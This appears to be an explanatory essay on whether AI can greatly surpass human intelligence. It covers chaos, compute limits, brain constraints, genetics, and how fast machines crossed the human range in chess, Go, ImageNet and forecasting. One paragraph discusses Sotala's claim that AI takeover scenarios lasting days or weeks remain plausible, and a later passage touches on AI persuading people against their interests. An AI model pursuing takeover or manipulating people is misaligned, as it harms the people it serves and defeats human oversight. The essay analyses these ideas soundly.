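In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so even a tiny uncertainty about the present soon ruins a forecast. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to argue that some tasks leave little room to outperform people. They distinguish tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly.

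Pinball is a convenient example. According to *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online reply to such arguments, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Suppose a forecast is useful as long as the error is below 10 millimetres. If the initial error is *ε* millimetres, the number of collisions one can predict is

$$n = \frac{\log(10/\varepsilon)}{\log 5}$$

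| Initial error | Collisions predicted |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1 |
| 1 micrometre | 5 |
| 1 nanometre | 10 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement makes only four or five more collisions predictable. A nanometre is a few atoms across, so there is little room to measure more precisely than that. A cleverer mind can't reason its way past this limit, because its measurements never contained the missing information.

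Weather works in a similar way. Heninger and Johnson report that simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Forecasts had improved steadily up to that limit, which the two tentatively attribute to exponentially growing computing power applied to an exponentially harder problem.

Chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but it is still unknown whether the whole brain does, and whether this affects what people decide.

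Intelligence can still be useful where detailed forecasts fail. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are sometimes predictable, as climate is when weather isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In the online discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter adds that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A pinball player with flippers needs to predict only the next bounce or two before correcting the ball's path, so quick reactions help more than a long forecast. Chaos therefore limits an AI's power only where success depends on predictions that chaos prevents.

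### How much room there might be in practice

Forethought tried to add up the distance to physical limits in units of effective compute, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints. Its estimates are:

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² | Efficiency of human learning, plus guesses about what could beat it |
| Better chips | 10⁶ | Landauer's limit |
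| More chips, powered on Earth | 10⁵ | A larger share of electricity for AI and far more solar power |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | a further 10⁹ | Solar power collected in space |

Multiplied together, these allow an increase of 10²³ on Earth and 10³² with the Sun's full output.

The software figure matters most here because it uses people as the reference point. Forethought projected that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. A human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If a computation in the model is worth as much as one in the brain, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, and software could improve by at least that factor. This part of the estimate covers only the gap between the model's efficiency and a human's.

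The rest of the room is above human level. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that removing such limits would add a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰. This brings the total to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, with 10¹² in the middle.

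MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise conclude that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and that the upper bound is probably far beyond the brain. This is hardly independent support, since they rely on the same figure of 10²⁴. The comparison may also overstate how efficiently people learn, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a language model starts from random numbers and may need part of its training to make up the difference.

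The least certain estimate is how far AI could exceed the brain's efficiency. In the online discussion *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson says he mostly interviewed people about possible improvements and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. He calls the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and agrees that the real uncertainty is much wider than his model's. The figures give reasonable grounds to doubt that the brain is near the limit of efficiency, but choosing between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ is close to guesswork.

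Effective compute is also an input, and how much ability it produces is a separate question. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 used 10⁵ to 10⁶ times as much effective training compute as GPT-2. That increase took OpenAI's models from grammatical but mostly meaningless text to competent answers about law and science. A factor of 10¹² would be at least two more increases of that size, but the calculation does not guarantee that each would bring as large an improvement as the last.

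### Whether AI will level off near us

Genewein and colleagues draw on this theory to conclude that AI probably won't stall near human level, at least if one counts many systems working together. Their report relies on the measure developed by Legg and Hutter, who are both co-authors.

The qualification about collectives matters because the conclusion rests partly on what machines gain from speed and copying. It could therefore be true even if no single AI became much cleverer than a person. Genewein and colleagues allow for this case, which could arise if training on human concepts prevents individual systems from forming new ones. They also say it will remain hard to predict when progress will stop and at what level. We can't tell from the physical and mathematical limits they list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

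There is a strong theoretical case for room above human intelligence, at least in many tasks. Theory doesn't show how hard it would be to get there, and Genewein and colleagues give a reason why it may never do so. For many problems, the only way to find out how good an approximation can be with little compute is to find one and run it. This difficulty has been proven for data compression, where no general method can work out in advance how much detail a shorter program will lose, so one has to try the programs.

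Theory doesn't settle the pace of progress either. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute brings one such gain a year. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, the same growth makes AI ten times as capable every year. Both are compatible with AIXI at the top of the scale and with every physical limit below it.

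## What brains and differences between people show

The human brain is the most capable mind anyone has studied, and several of its limits have little to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis, and every child has to learn from scratch what the last generation knew. Machines that escape these limits might surpass people without better methods than the brain's.

### What holds the brain back

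The main constraints, in round figures, are these:

| Constraint | Human brain | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts, about a fifth of what a resting body uses | 100 megawatts in a large data centre |
| Speed of the parts | A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second | A chip goes through billions of cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
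| Size | About 1,350 cubic centimetres in an adult, under 400 at birth | As large as the building |
| Working memory | Four to seven items at once | Hundreds of thousands of words of input |
| Learning time | 1.1 billion seconds by the age of 35 | Thousands of chips learning in parallel |

Machines clearly don't share the brain's limits on size, speed and learning time. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 1.5 billion words in 35 years, whereas developers train language models on around ten trillion. Developers can also copy a trained model, while people who want a dead expert's skill have to learn it themselves.

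Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (preprint 2016, published 2017) points out that giving a simulated brain more computer memory would not enlarge its working memory. People with better working memory may be better at ignoring what is irrelevant, which depends on how the brain is organised. A language model can likewise have a whole book in its input and still miss how two chapters are related.

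People disagree about how much more computation a machine could get from each watt than a brain does. Forethought estimates that the brain is more than half a million times less efficient than Landauer's principle allows. A commenter in *discussion how broad is the human cognitive spectrum* estimates a far smaller gap, arguing that an analogue multiplication as precise as a synapse's takes about 100,000 charge carriers. The brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second would then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, so a 20-watt brain would use only 20 to 200 times the minimum. But that minimum is for a machine that computes the way a synapse does, and a company can also give a machine more power than a brain uses.

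Sotala thinks it would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level that the birth canal and the food supply allow. Sotala also mentions the possibility that returns were diminishing all along but stayed high enough for evolution to keep increasing intelligence. Progress would then get harder at every level, as Kelly thinks it does in AI.

A comment on the economics site Econlib argues that because intelligence varies with brain size among people, a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far more intelligent than anyone yet observed. But the correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.3, and good childhood nutrition may raise both, so the correlation is a weak basis for extrapolating to a brain ten times as large.

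### Barely clever enough

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably close to the stupidest species that could start a technological civilisation, because civilisation develops much faster than intelligence evolves. Our ancestors' brains took about three million years to roughly triple in volume, from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres. People began farming about 12,000 years ago and built computers some 400 generations later. A species that gradually gets cleverer will therefore start a civilisation soon after it becomes able to, and will build computers before it has evolved to be much cleverer.

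Harsh climates or small populations may have kept humans from farming long after they were clever enough to do it. Even if so, we would still be close to the minimum needed, because at the average past rate brains would have grown only about 12 percent in the 300,000 years our species has existed.

We can't infer the maximum from this argument, and there is some sign that evolution had already stopped producing worthwhile gains. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that our recent ancestors weren't under strong pressure to grow bigger ones. Perhaps larger heads killed too many mothers in childbirth or larger brains needed too much food, neither of which would matter to an engineer. Or perhaps more thinking no longer brought much benefit. We can't tell from skulls alone which explanation is right.

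Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long argued that takeoff could be very fast, draws a more optimistic conclusion about returns from the same record. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he infers that larger brains became more valuable as our ancestors' mental "software" improved. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with 5 percent less brain tissue. If extra thinking is worth little, natural selection will shrink the brain, freeing energy for other uses. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it required. Similarly, when lighting becomes cheaper, people can buy so much more of it that their total bill rises.

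Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which Sotala takes as evidence that steady gains in intelligence don't always need exponentially more hardware. In *Cascades Cycles Insight*, Yudkowsky adds that natural selection didn't speed up as brains grew. Instead, one easy improvement happened to lead to another, and then another. He admits that this is a sample of one, from a process very unlike human design.

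Our ancestors' brains may have grown at a steady pace even though intelligence was getting harder to improve. If they competed mainly with each other, cleverer rivals would have strengthened the selection for intelligence, which could have offset the increasing difficulty.

Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees also comes from language, which lets millions of people build on each other's discoveries. A Moon landing depends on the abilities of a whole civilisation, and only partly on those of any single brain. If a species can learn to accumulate knowledge only once, AI can't repeat that gain. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every threshold of this kind, since people still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. Software can be copied, so AI may make another large gain here, but nobody has measured how large it would be.

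### From mouse to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line. He places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and continues the line far to the right. He argues that all human brains have the same parts, so Einstein's can differ from anyone else's only by small adjustments. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing and objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

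Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives a genetic reason for the similarity. Suppose a new mental faculty needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly ever favour the complete set. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of its parts, and no genius has a faculty that other people lack entirely. The commenter who estimated the brain's minimum power argues that human brains use similar amounts of energy, so one can be at most ten times better than another, and thinks the real difference is closer to twofold.

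If the distance between an average person and Einstein is that small, AI that improves steadily should cross it almost at once. In Scott Alexander's version of this argument, in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, AI might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Yet machines took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, and people with very similar brains perform very differently. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

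Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains how similar brains can perform so differently without being easy to improve. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Their owner could fix one in an afternoon. But an inventor whose best car goes two miles an hour couldn't make it fast with a similar repair, because it has no rocket engine. The best people may likewise be better-built copies of the same design as everyone else. An AI that performs like a mediocre person is not a faulty copy of a brain like Einstein's, so repairing faults wouldn't bring it to his level.

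Harmful mutations would produce such differences in any case. Suppose each child has one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain, and each such mutation reduces its carrier's number of children by 1 percent. Mutations accumulate until people carry an average of 100, when selection removes one per person each generation (1 percent of 100) and so balances the new ones. Chance then gives most people between 80 and 120. The figures are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain. Grace concludes that we can learn little about that difficulty from the spread of human ability without knowing more about what causes the spread.

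Alexander likes this explanation but finds it incomplete. It accounts for differences between people, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far greater than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considers several other ways to reconcile this difference in gaps with the slow progress of machines.

One explanation is that brains evolved for other work and do chess or arithmetic very inefficiently. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful computer is locked to run only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. People would then differ at such tasks mainly in how much of their brain they can use for them. But driving doesn't seem to fit this explanation. It uses vision and movement, which evolution did shape, yet when Alexander wrote in 2017, self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human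 drivers.

Another is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so on average they come out in the human range. Alexander agrees that this happens, but finds it odd that the average falls within the human range so often.

He comes to take seriously the idea that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large. Among 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450, and the smallest brain was 550 cubic centimetres larger than a big chimpanzee's. On the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with the size expected for an animal's body, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger in points (5 against 2).

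So the answer depends on which arithmetic is used, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence to settle which is right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single line, as Kelly does. They expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and warn against inferring broad ability from a high score on something like an IQ test.

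If Alexander's last explanation is right, AI would take a long time to cross the human range but might then improve easily beyond it. Evolution would have raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that a working design can improve much further with more inputs, as engineers can enlarge a hydrogen bomb by adding hydrogen. Alexander noted that AI progress in 2017 didn't fit this pattern, because every better chess engine took a lot of work. Language models have since come closer to it, because developers have improved them largely by adding computing power and data.

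The width of the human range doesn't show how far the scale of intelligence extends above it. In Yudkowsky's drawing of that scale, the part to the right of humans is an assumption that needs separate support.

### Combining the best genes

Genetics gives more direct evidence that intelligence could exceed that of the smartest people. In the invented example, a person with none of the 100 harmful mutations would be ten standard deviations above average, if the mutations' effects add up and cause all the variation. The chance of being born that way is about 1 in 10⁴³, so no such person has ever lived. If geniuses are just people with fewer harmful mutations, then even they have many.

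The physicist Stephen Hsu, as Alexander reports, calculated that genetic engineering taken to its limit could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. The figure follows from simple statistics. Suppose 5,000 genes affect intelligence equally and each person has two copies of each, with an even chance that any copy is the better version. The number of better copies a person has is then like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, which averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 better copies would be a hundred standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, we would expect none of the people who have ever lived to reach even eight.

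In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated the IQ gain from choosing among a couple's embryos. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among the embryos and a perfectly accurate genetic test. On average, the best of two embryos is about 4 points above the average for the couple's embryos, the best of ten 11.5, the best of a hundred 19 and the best of a thousand 24. Each tenfold increase in embryos brings a smaller gain than the one before. Repeating the selection over several generations raises IQ more than adding embryos does, because each new generation mixes the genes again. They estimated that choosing one in ten for ten generations would add less than 130 points.

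These sums may become inaccurate well before they reach such high values. Geneticists measure a variant's effect in people with an ordinary mixture of other variants. In someone with thousands of unusual variants, the same variant may help less or even do harm. Variants that help the brain can also harm the rest of the body. Breeders have produced chickens that grow to more than four times the weight of 1950s birds at the same age, but many have weak legs and failing hearts. The size of the human head would also limit how large a brain with every favourable variant could grow.

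Even if the extrapolation breaks down at a tenth of Hsu's figure, the result would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. This is fairly strong evidence that the human design has room for improvement, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI could use that room. A geneticist starts with a working brain and variants already tested in nature, whereas AI developers have to invent their own improvements.

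### What better experts would do

Sotala examines what it would take to be better than a human expert, and divides expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations. An experienced firefighter usually recognises the kind of fire and knows at once what to do. If the case is unfamiliar, the firefighter imagines what would happen, for instance how a rescue harness would pull on the person wearing it. Both abilities depend on practice with good feedback, which is why weather forecasters become real experts and stockbrokers mostly don't.

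The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, and suspected that limited working memory is the reason. Sotala expects an AI with more working memory to run much larger simulations, and to investigate several parts of a question at once while sharing findings among them. A forecasting tournament shows that modest improvements can matter a great deal. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They probably didn't weigh vastly more factors, since some divided only a few hours a day among many questions.

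Sotala argues that AI could learn to recognize patterns faster than people and from less data, often by studying existing records. A chess player can cover up a grandmaster's next move, guess it and then check, and an AI could do the same with almost everything people have written down. The method works well for mathematics and software. Physics would probably need new experiments, and an AI predicting people would have to test its guesses against what they do.

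Sotala concludes that limits on prediction do little to limit AI's abilities in practice, and that takeover scenarios lasting days or weeks "remain within the range of plausibility". The first conclusion is well supported for fields with good feedback. The second rests on Sotala not having found a minimum time that AI would need for a takeover, which is a reason not to rule out such scenarios but doesn't give us reason to expect them.

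### Chollet on genius and its setting

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that our environment limits us more than our brains do, and that a better brain gains little without a better environment. A clever child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He argues that if brains were the main limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve major outstanding problems and have exceptional control over their surroundings, but that in practice they don't.

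The evidence on achievement is mixed. Sotala cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, which shows that ability continues to matter within the top 1 percent. In the lowest quarter of that top 1 percent, 20 percent earned doctorates and 3.8 percent had patents, compared with 32 and 7.5 percent in the highest quarter. Among people at the level of one in 10,000, 19 percent had patents. Higher ability clearly goes with more achievement, contrary to the strongest reading of Chollet's claim, but most people even at the one-in-10,000 level had no patent.

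Yudkowsky replies that even the greatest geniuses differ from other people only within a tiny range. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his career shows little about what such a mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but inferring from this that no human could would have been a mistake. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game, which no human genius could have done. These are good reasons not to treat the best people as a ceiling. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so the example doesn't answer Chollet's point about settings where learning requires contact with the world.

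Chollet also holds that intelligence belongs largely to civilisation, with its books, tools and billions of brains, so no single AI could outdo civilisation at building AI. Yudkowsky argues that people combine their thinking badly, partly because speech is so slow, and points to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. He grants that other things can hold research back. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, he guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 rather than 1,000, because they would still have to wait for their experiments.

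In a later post, Chollet gives a different reason to expect little room for intelligence above the human level. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where past some point there is hardly anything left to gain. Chollet thinks people are already near that point, and that they can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from tools such as notebooks and calculators. Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

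Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still relate only about seven of them at once. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, accounts for how hundreds or thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another, which nobody can do in their head. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 known protein structures, so it isn't evidence that machines can learn from less experience than we need. Forethought guesses that machines could eventually learn at least 10,000 times more efficiently than the brain, which contradicts Chollet, but neither has a measurement. Even if Chollet is right about efficiency, a machine with more experience and a larger working memory can still far surpass people.

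## What happened in tasks where machines passed the best people

Machines have passed the best people at some tasks, and at several of these they kept improving for years. If progress slows where human examples run out, machines should improve more slowly after reaching about the level of the best human. AI Impacts published case studies in 2020 with the dates needed to check this. For each task, its researchers dated the first attempt by a machine, the point where machines matched a human beginner, and the point where they passed a champion or trained expert. They then followed progress up to 2020, or to perfect play.

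### Decades to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human. A program reached beginner level, about 800 Elo, in 1957. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, but the stronger player can lose a match, so AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date. That year a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, above Kasparov's record rating of 2851.

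Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human ability. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts them above beginner level by 1987 and above the best human in 2017. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May of that year. Three games are weak evidence, but a new version in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Even if the May version could have won only 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have been roughly his equal. The October version used a new method, learning entirely from games against itself, and its gain came around the level of the best humans, where progress should have stalled if going beyond that level were harder.

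AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts about 38 years from a program that Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 to Chinook, which took the world title in 1994. Chinook had drawn six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, when he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. The forum post *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years from a better-than-average program to an unbeatable one in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

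The video game StarCraft is a less complete case. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that AI took about two decades to go from beginner to high professional level. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa 5–0, but he was only about 13th in that year's standings. Many observers attributed the win to speed and accuracy that no person could match, and in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) Korzekwa thinks they were mostly right. DeepMind later limited the program's speed and its view of the map to roughly what a human player has. Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players* reports that it then outranked 99.8 percent of players, which still doesn't put it above the best one.

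Progress was much faster in image classification. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people took the test, and their median score was 81 percent. A trained annotator got about 95 percent. Programs passed the untrained people in 2012 and the annotator in 2015.

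| Task | Time to cross the human range | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 years, 1957–2006 | At least 14 more years of progress |
| Go | Over 30 years, to 2017 | At least 3 more years |
| Draughts | About 38 years, 1956–1994 | Perfect play in 2007 |
| Limit hold'em poker | 18 years from above average, 1997–2015 | Nothing left to gain against a perfect opponent |
| StarCraft | About 20 years, to high professional level | No clear lead over the best human |
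| ImageNet | 3 years, 2012–2015 | Slower gains |

People have drawn opposite lessons from this record. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) takes it as a sign that general AI would also need some time to get from the level of the least skilled worker to that of an AI researcher. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, stresses that in chess and Go, machines took only years to go from matching the best players to far surpassing them. Both descriptions fit a machine that improves at a constant rate. The human range in chess spans about 2,000 Elo points, which takes decades to cross, but a lead of 400 points is enough to score 91 percent against the best players.

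The wide gap between beginners and champions may also have little to do with intelligence. A commenter on Grace's article suggests that the two may differ mostly in training, like a language model before and after further training on British history. Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from training. If most of it does, the decades in the table reflect how much people can improve with practice, and AI could cross the range of ability among untrained people much faster.

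### Chess ratings on both sides of the champion

Chess has the best data for finding a bend. The Elo system predicts a player's score from the difference between two ratings:

$$\text{expected score of A} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 50-point Elo lead gives an expected score of 57 percent, whether the players are beginners or champions. Equal Elo gaps therefore mean equal gaps in results, though gaining the same number of points doesn't necessarily take the same effort at every level.

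Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957, when they started at 800, and 2006, when Rybka reached 2902. They then gained about 47 a year to reach the 3558 that AI Impacts reports for July 2020. (Starting the later period from Kasparov's 2851 gives 50, but this counts points that Rybka already had.) The difference between 43 and 47 is too small to matter, because the 1957 figure comes from a graph without sources. If the 1957 program was worth 600 points instead, the earlier rate is also 47.

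An average over half a century could hide a change near the crossing, so it helps to break the record into shorter periods. These use the Swedish list's leader at the end of each year from 1984:

| Period | Leading rating | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1631 | 31 |
| 1984–1996 | 1631 to 2337 | 59 |
| 1996–2006 | 2337 to 2902 | 57 |
| 2006–2016 | 2902 to 3366 | 46 |
| 2016–2023 | 3366 to 3586 | 31 |

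Chess engines improved somewhat more slowly in the decade after they passed the human champion than in the decade before, but the timing doesn't suggest that passing the champion caused the slowdown. The leading rating jumped by 303 points between 2007 and 2008, when the testers moved to a four-core processor, then rose by only three points in the five years to 2013. It gained another 332 points over the next seven years, so the plateau about 350 points above the best human was not a ceiling.

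Near the end of the record, progress was slowest between 2020 and 2023, when the leading engine gained 13 Elo points. Draws may explain much of this. If neither side can force a win against good play, two nearly perfect engines will draw almost every game, and the Elo gap between them will shrink towards zero. Pohl (2026) runs long matches between engines from openings chosen to make draws less common, yet 63 percent of the games are still drawn. In those matches the leading engine, Stockfish, gained 94 points between its June 2023 and September 2026 releases, or about 30 a year. The older version scored 36.9 percent against the newer one, almost exactly as expected from the Elo formula for a 94-point gap.

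Pohl sets the September release, Stockfish 19, at 3905 as a reference point and warns that this isn't a human Elo. Subtracting the human record of 2882 from it therefore doesn't measure the engine's lead over people. Ratings are comparable only among players who have met directly or through common opponents, and strong engines now play almost entirely against other engines. Pohl gives the previous release 3875 points, while Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess variants with shuffled starting positions. The Swedish list is better for comparing engines with humans because its testers calibrated it against human players in 2000, but by 2020 that calibration was two decades old.

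Chess ratings can rise steadily even when each gain takes more effort than the last. Grace reports that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. Where gains come from hardware, each one therefore takes twice as much computing power as the last, for weak programs and champions alike. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rose throughout, but computing power grew fast enough to keep ratings rising steadily. Grace also estimates, very roughly, that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 Elo points. If AI built on similar principles gained that much from each doubling of hardware, it could cross the human range several times faster than chess programs did.

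After a machine beats the champion, the next milestone is the point where human advice stops helping it. In chess, Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person working with an engine could beat the strongest engine alone. According to the essay *AI is not normal technology*, the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013, seven years after Rybka passed the best human. Human judgement therefore still helped for some years after machines were ahead.

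### Slowdowns caused by the scale

In draughts, the best play reached the limit set by the rules. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position, and worked out how. Tinsley had already drawn all six of his games with the program Chinook in 1994, so by this measure a perfect program could not have done better against him. Programs could still get better at beating weaker players, but progress at the top ended because there was nothing left to gain, and examples of better play would not have helped.

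Progress on ImageNet slowed soon after machines passed the trained annotator, which looks more like the predicted bend, but slower gains were unavoidable on that scale. The leading programs had just improved by about 11 percentage points in three years, and a program that is wrong 4.5 percent of the time can improve by at most 4.5 points. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds that around 6 percent of the ImageNet labels are wrong. It also cites an analysis of a program with a 3.3 percent error rate in the 2016 contest. Only 43 percent of those errors, or about 1.4 percent of all images, were real mistakes. The rest came from bad labels, from near-synonyms such as "monitor" and "desktop computer", and from pictures where the labelled object was hard to notice.

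Medical tests have a similar problem when a panel of doctors decides the right answer. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* follows programs that look for eye damage caused by diabetes. In 1996 an early program caught 88 percent of cases and correctly cleared 84 percent of healthy eyes. Individual specialists averaged 82 and 95 percent. Twenty years later a Google program reached 97.5 and 93.4 percent, about level with the specialists overall. The researchers scored both against the pooled judgement of several experts, so a program that saw something the whole panel had missed would have lost marks. Practical conditions can matter more than the last few points of accuracy. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a Thai trial in which a program matched retina specialists, but only on usable photographs. It rejected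 between 8 and 39 percent of photographs for poor quality.

A bend in the progress curve near human level can come from the task, the labels or the arithmetic of percentages. None of the three affects chess for hundreds of rating points above the human champion, and progress over that range shows no clear bend.

It would be risky to expect the same of AI research or medicine. Chess and Go have exact rules, a program can play millions of games for the price of the electricity, and the result of every game is certain. With feedback like that, engineers hardly need human examples, so even if a lack of examples above human level slows progress elsewhere, it should cause little trouble in games. The choice of cases also favours success, because it leaves out tasks on which machines stalled just below the best people. A better test would use tasks picked in advance because someone expected machines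 to stall on them.

### Tasks people may already do almost as well as possible

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines far outperform people at chess mainly because they are faster, and that speed doesn't matter in most real work. They expect AI to "blow past human performance" in relatively few real tasks. In many others, they think chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit.

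They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. In an interview with the digital rights group EFF, Narayanan said that no magic piece of text could persuade someone of something they never wanted to believe.

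The speed explanation seems too narrow. *AI is not normal technology* gives protein structure prediction as a counterexample, where earlier methods had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy and AlphaFold reached about 90. Nobody could have closed that gap by thinking for longer. But this doesn't refute the prediction about forecasting and persuasion, since a protein's shape is already determined, while the result of next year's election may not be.

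### Forecasting

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose the best probability anyone could give, knowing everything there is to know, is *p*, and the forecaster says *f*. The expected score is then

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

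Better forecasting can reduce only the squared term. If the true chance is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 60 has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70, still has an expected score of 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that the squared term is already small for good human forecasters. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows *p* for a real election.

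The largest comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers can't be in a model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the others from data series such as share prices. According to figures collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.096 in 2024 and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.122 with access to the crowd's forecast and 0.136 without it.

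By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI. It had to extrapolate from superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

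Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is relevant because the prediction was mostly about teams. It also suspects that some systems copy the market. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

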